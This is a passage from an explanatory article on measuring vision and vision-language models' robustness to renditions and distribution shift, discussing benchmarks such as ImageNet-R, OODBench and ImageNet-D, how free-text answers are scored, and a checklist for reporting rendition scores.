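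In tests whose predictions the researchers had fixed in advance, the models this method chose had an average error of 18.8% on new pictures from two collections, Objects365 and OpenImages, compared with 30.4% when choosing the model with the fewest errors on ordinary questions. On a third collection, COCO, the method had no clear benefit because nearly all the models answered the misleading questions correctly. The method also needed 650 to 1,200 labelled examples per collection to estimate how often the scene misleads.

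A model's reliance on one cue was a poor predictor of its reliance on another. Models that relied on the scene were not noticeably more likely to rely on misleading text pasted onto the picture. But reliance on pasted text predicted which models would be fooled by real handwritten stickers, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across nine models not used to design the method.

Mohammad and Younis did not test renditions, but researchers could adapt their design to do so. They could measure how much a misleading texture raises each model's error on edited photographs, estimate how many renditions have such textures, and use both results to predict how the models rank on ImageNet-R. Comparing the predicted ranking with the actual one would be a harder test of the texture explanation than a correlation with shape bias.

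*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested ten older vision-language models on about 40,000 yes-or-no items using ordinary photographs and street scenes. It used two models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to flag an object as out-of-distribution if its name matched the picture poorly or another name matched better. The hard group contains the objects flagged by both models. GPT-4o answered 92.0% of the ordinary items correctly but only 65.1% of the hard ones, where guessing would give 50%.

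This drop is large, but the term "out-of-distribution" is misleading here. A bicycle at the edge of a street photograph may match its name poorly because it is small, even if the training data were full of bicycles. Choosing objects that CLIP handles badly also favours objects that are hard for any model. The result shows that GPT-4o missed many inconspicuous objects, but it is weak evidence of how the model would handle an unfamiliar style.

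Newer models still lose accuracy under some distribution shifts. *AdaLoop* (2026) tests them on 24 kinds of visual puzzle, including jigsaws and paper folding. GPT-6 Astra solved 92.6% of the in-distribution puzzles and 80.6% of the out-of-distribution ones, while Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 71.3% to 48.7%. These puzzles test spatial reasoning more than recognition, so a model could do badly on them and still recognize the objects in ImageNet-R.

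### Why free-text answers are harder to score

A 200-class classifier's answer either matches the label or doesn't. A model that answers in its own words might call a knitted whippet "a dog", "a greyhound", "a soft toy" or "knitting". The first is correct but too broad, the second is close but wrong, and the last two describe the picture accurately without naming the class. Whoever scores the test has to decide which of these answers to count as correct, and that decision could change the score by far more than the difference between two good models.

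Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer matches the label. Mohammad and Younis did this when they asked models to name objects in photographs, using the judge for answers that did not match the label exactly. In a sample of 300 answers, the judge agreed with a separate reading of the label and answer 95% of the time. That is accurate enough to detect a sticker that fools a model on a third of the pictures, but not to score models on ImageNet-R, where the best classifiers get only 3.5% wrong and the judge's mistakes could outnumber the model's.

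Giving the model the list of 200 classes removes the need for the judge but makes the task easier. The model no longer has to produce "whippet" on its own, and it can rule out "soft toy" because that isn't on the list.

The form of the question also affects which cues a model appears to use. A model's reliance on cues in yes-or-no questions did not predict its reliance on them when it named objects freely (rank correlation −0.02). A cue test should therefore use the same answer format as the rendition test it is meant to explain.

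### Labelling or changing one factor

A rendition set changes many things at once. Two other kinds of test make it easier to see which change matters. The first adds labels to existing photographs. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) explains that ImageNet-X labels how ImageNet's pictures differ from what is typical of their class, in factors such as pose, background and texture. If a model gets 15% of all the photographs wrong but 30% of those with an unusual texture, texture is worth investigating as a cause of the errors.

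These labels don't establish a cause, because unusual features tend to occur together. An animal in a strange pose, for example, may also be partly hidden. But the labels apply to real, unedited photographs. Researchers could label ImageNet-R in the same way. Recording whether each rendition has a blank background, a distorted outline or a new surface would make the set's single score far more informative.

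In the second kind of test, researchers create pictures and choose what to change. ImageNet-D uses an image generator to show objects with unusual backgrounds, textures or materials. (The subset of DomainNet with ImageNet's classes is also called ImageNet-D.) Generating pictures gives researchers more control than labels do, but the generator may also change the object's shape or produce something that people would struggle to name. The collection is also weighted towards pictures that several models got wrong, so models' overall accuracy on it exaggerates how often such changes cause errors. Comparing results for backgrounds, textures and materials is safer than quoting the overall accuracy.

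### How to report a rendition score

A reader can interpret a rendition score properly if the researchers take these steps:

1. State how the model chose its answers. If it used class names, give the full wording. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) uses "This is an artistic rendering of" for ImageNet-R and "This is a sketch of a" for ImageNet-Sketch, which tells the model what medium to expect. If the model adapted during the test, state how many test pictures it could use before answering.

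2. Match the classes. Give accuracy on ImageNet-R and on photographs of the same 200 classes, with the same restriction on the answers. For a modified model, give the original model's scores as well. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* provides corrected labels for ImageNet's photographs, but using them without also correcting the renditions could make the accuracy gap look larger than it is.

3. Break the result down by style. The search terms that Hendrycks and colleagues used, such as cartoon, tattoo and origami, are natural groups. Give the number of pictures and the margin of error for each, since some groups will be small.

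4. Say what is known about renditions in the training data. Estimate their share with a classifier or a hand-checked sample, and say whether the data included the tested styles and classes. PEcore G learned from 5.4 billion web pictures. If renditions were as common there as in LAION, it saw about 750 million of them. If the developer has not released the data, report the share as unknown.

5. Check the errors by hand. For a model at 96.5% on ImageNet-R, one person could look at all 1,050. Report how many have a wrong label, how many have more than one reasonable answer and how many are real mistakes.

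6. Run a separate cue test on the same model. Score shape and texture separately, and swap the backgrounds of some photographs. If the claim is that a new training method reduces reliance on texture, test the model with and without that method, and show that the new version loses less accuracy when texture is weakened.
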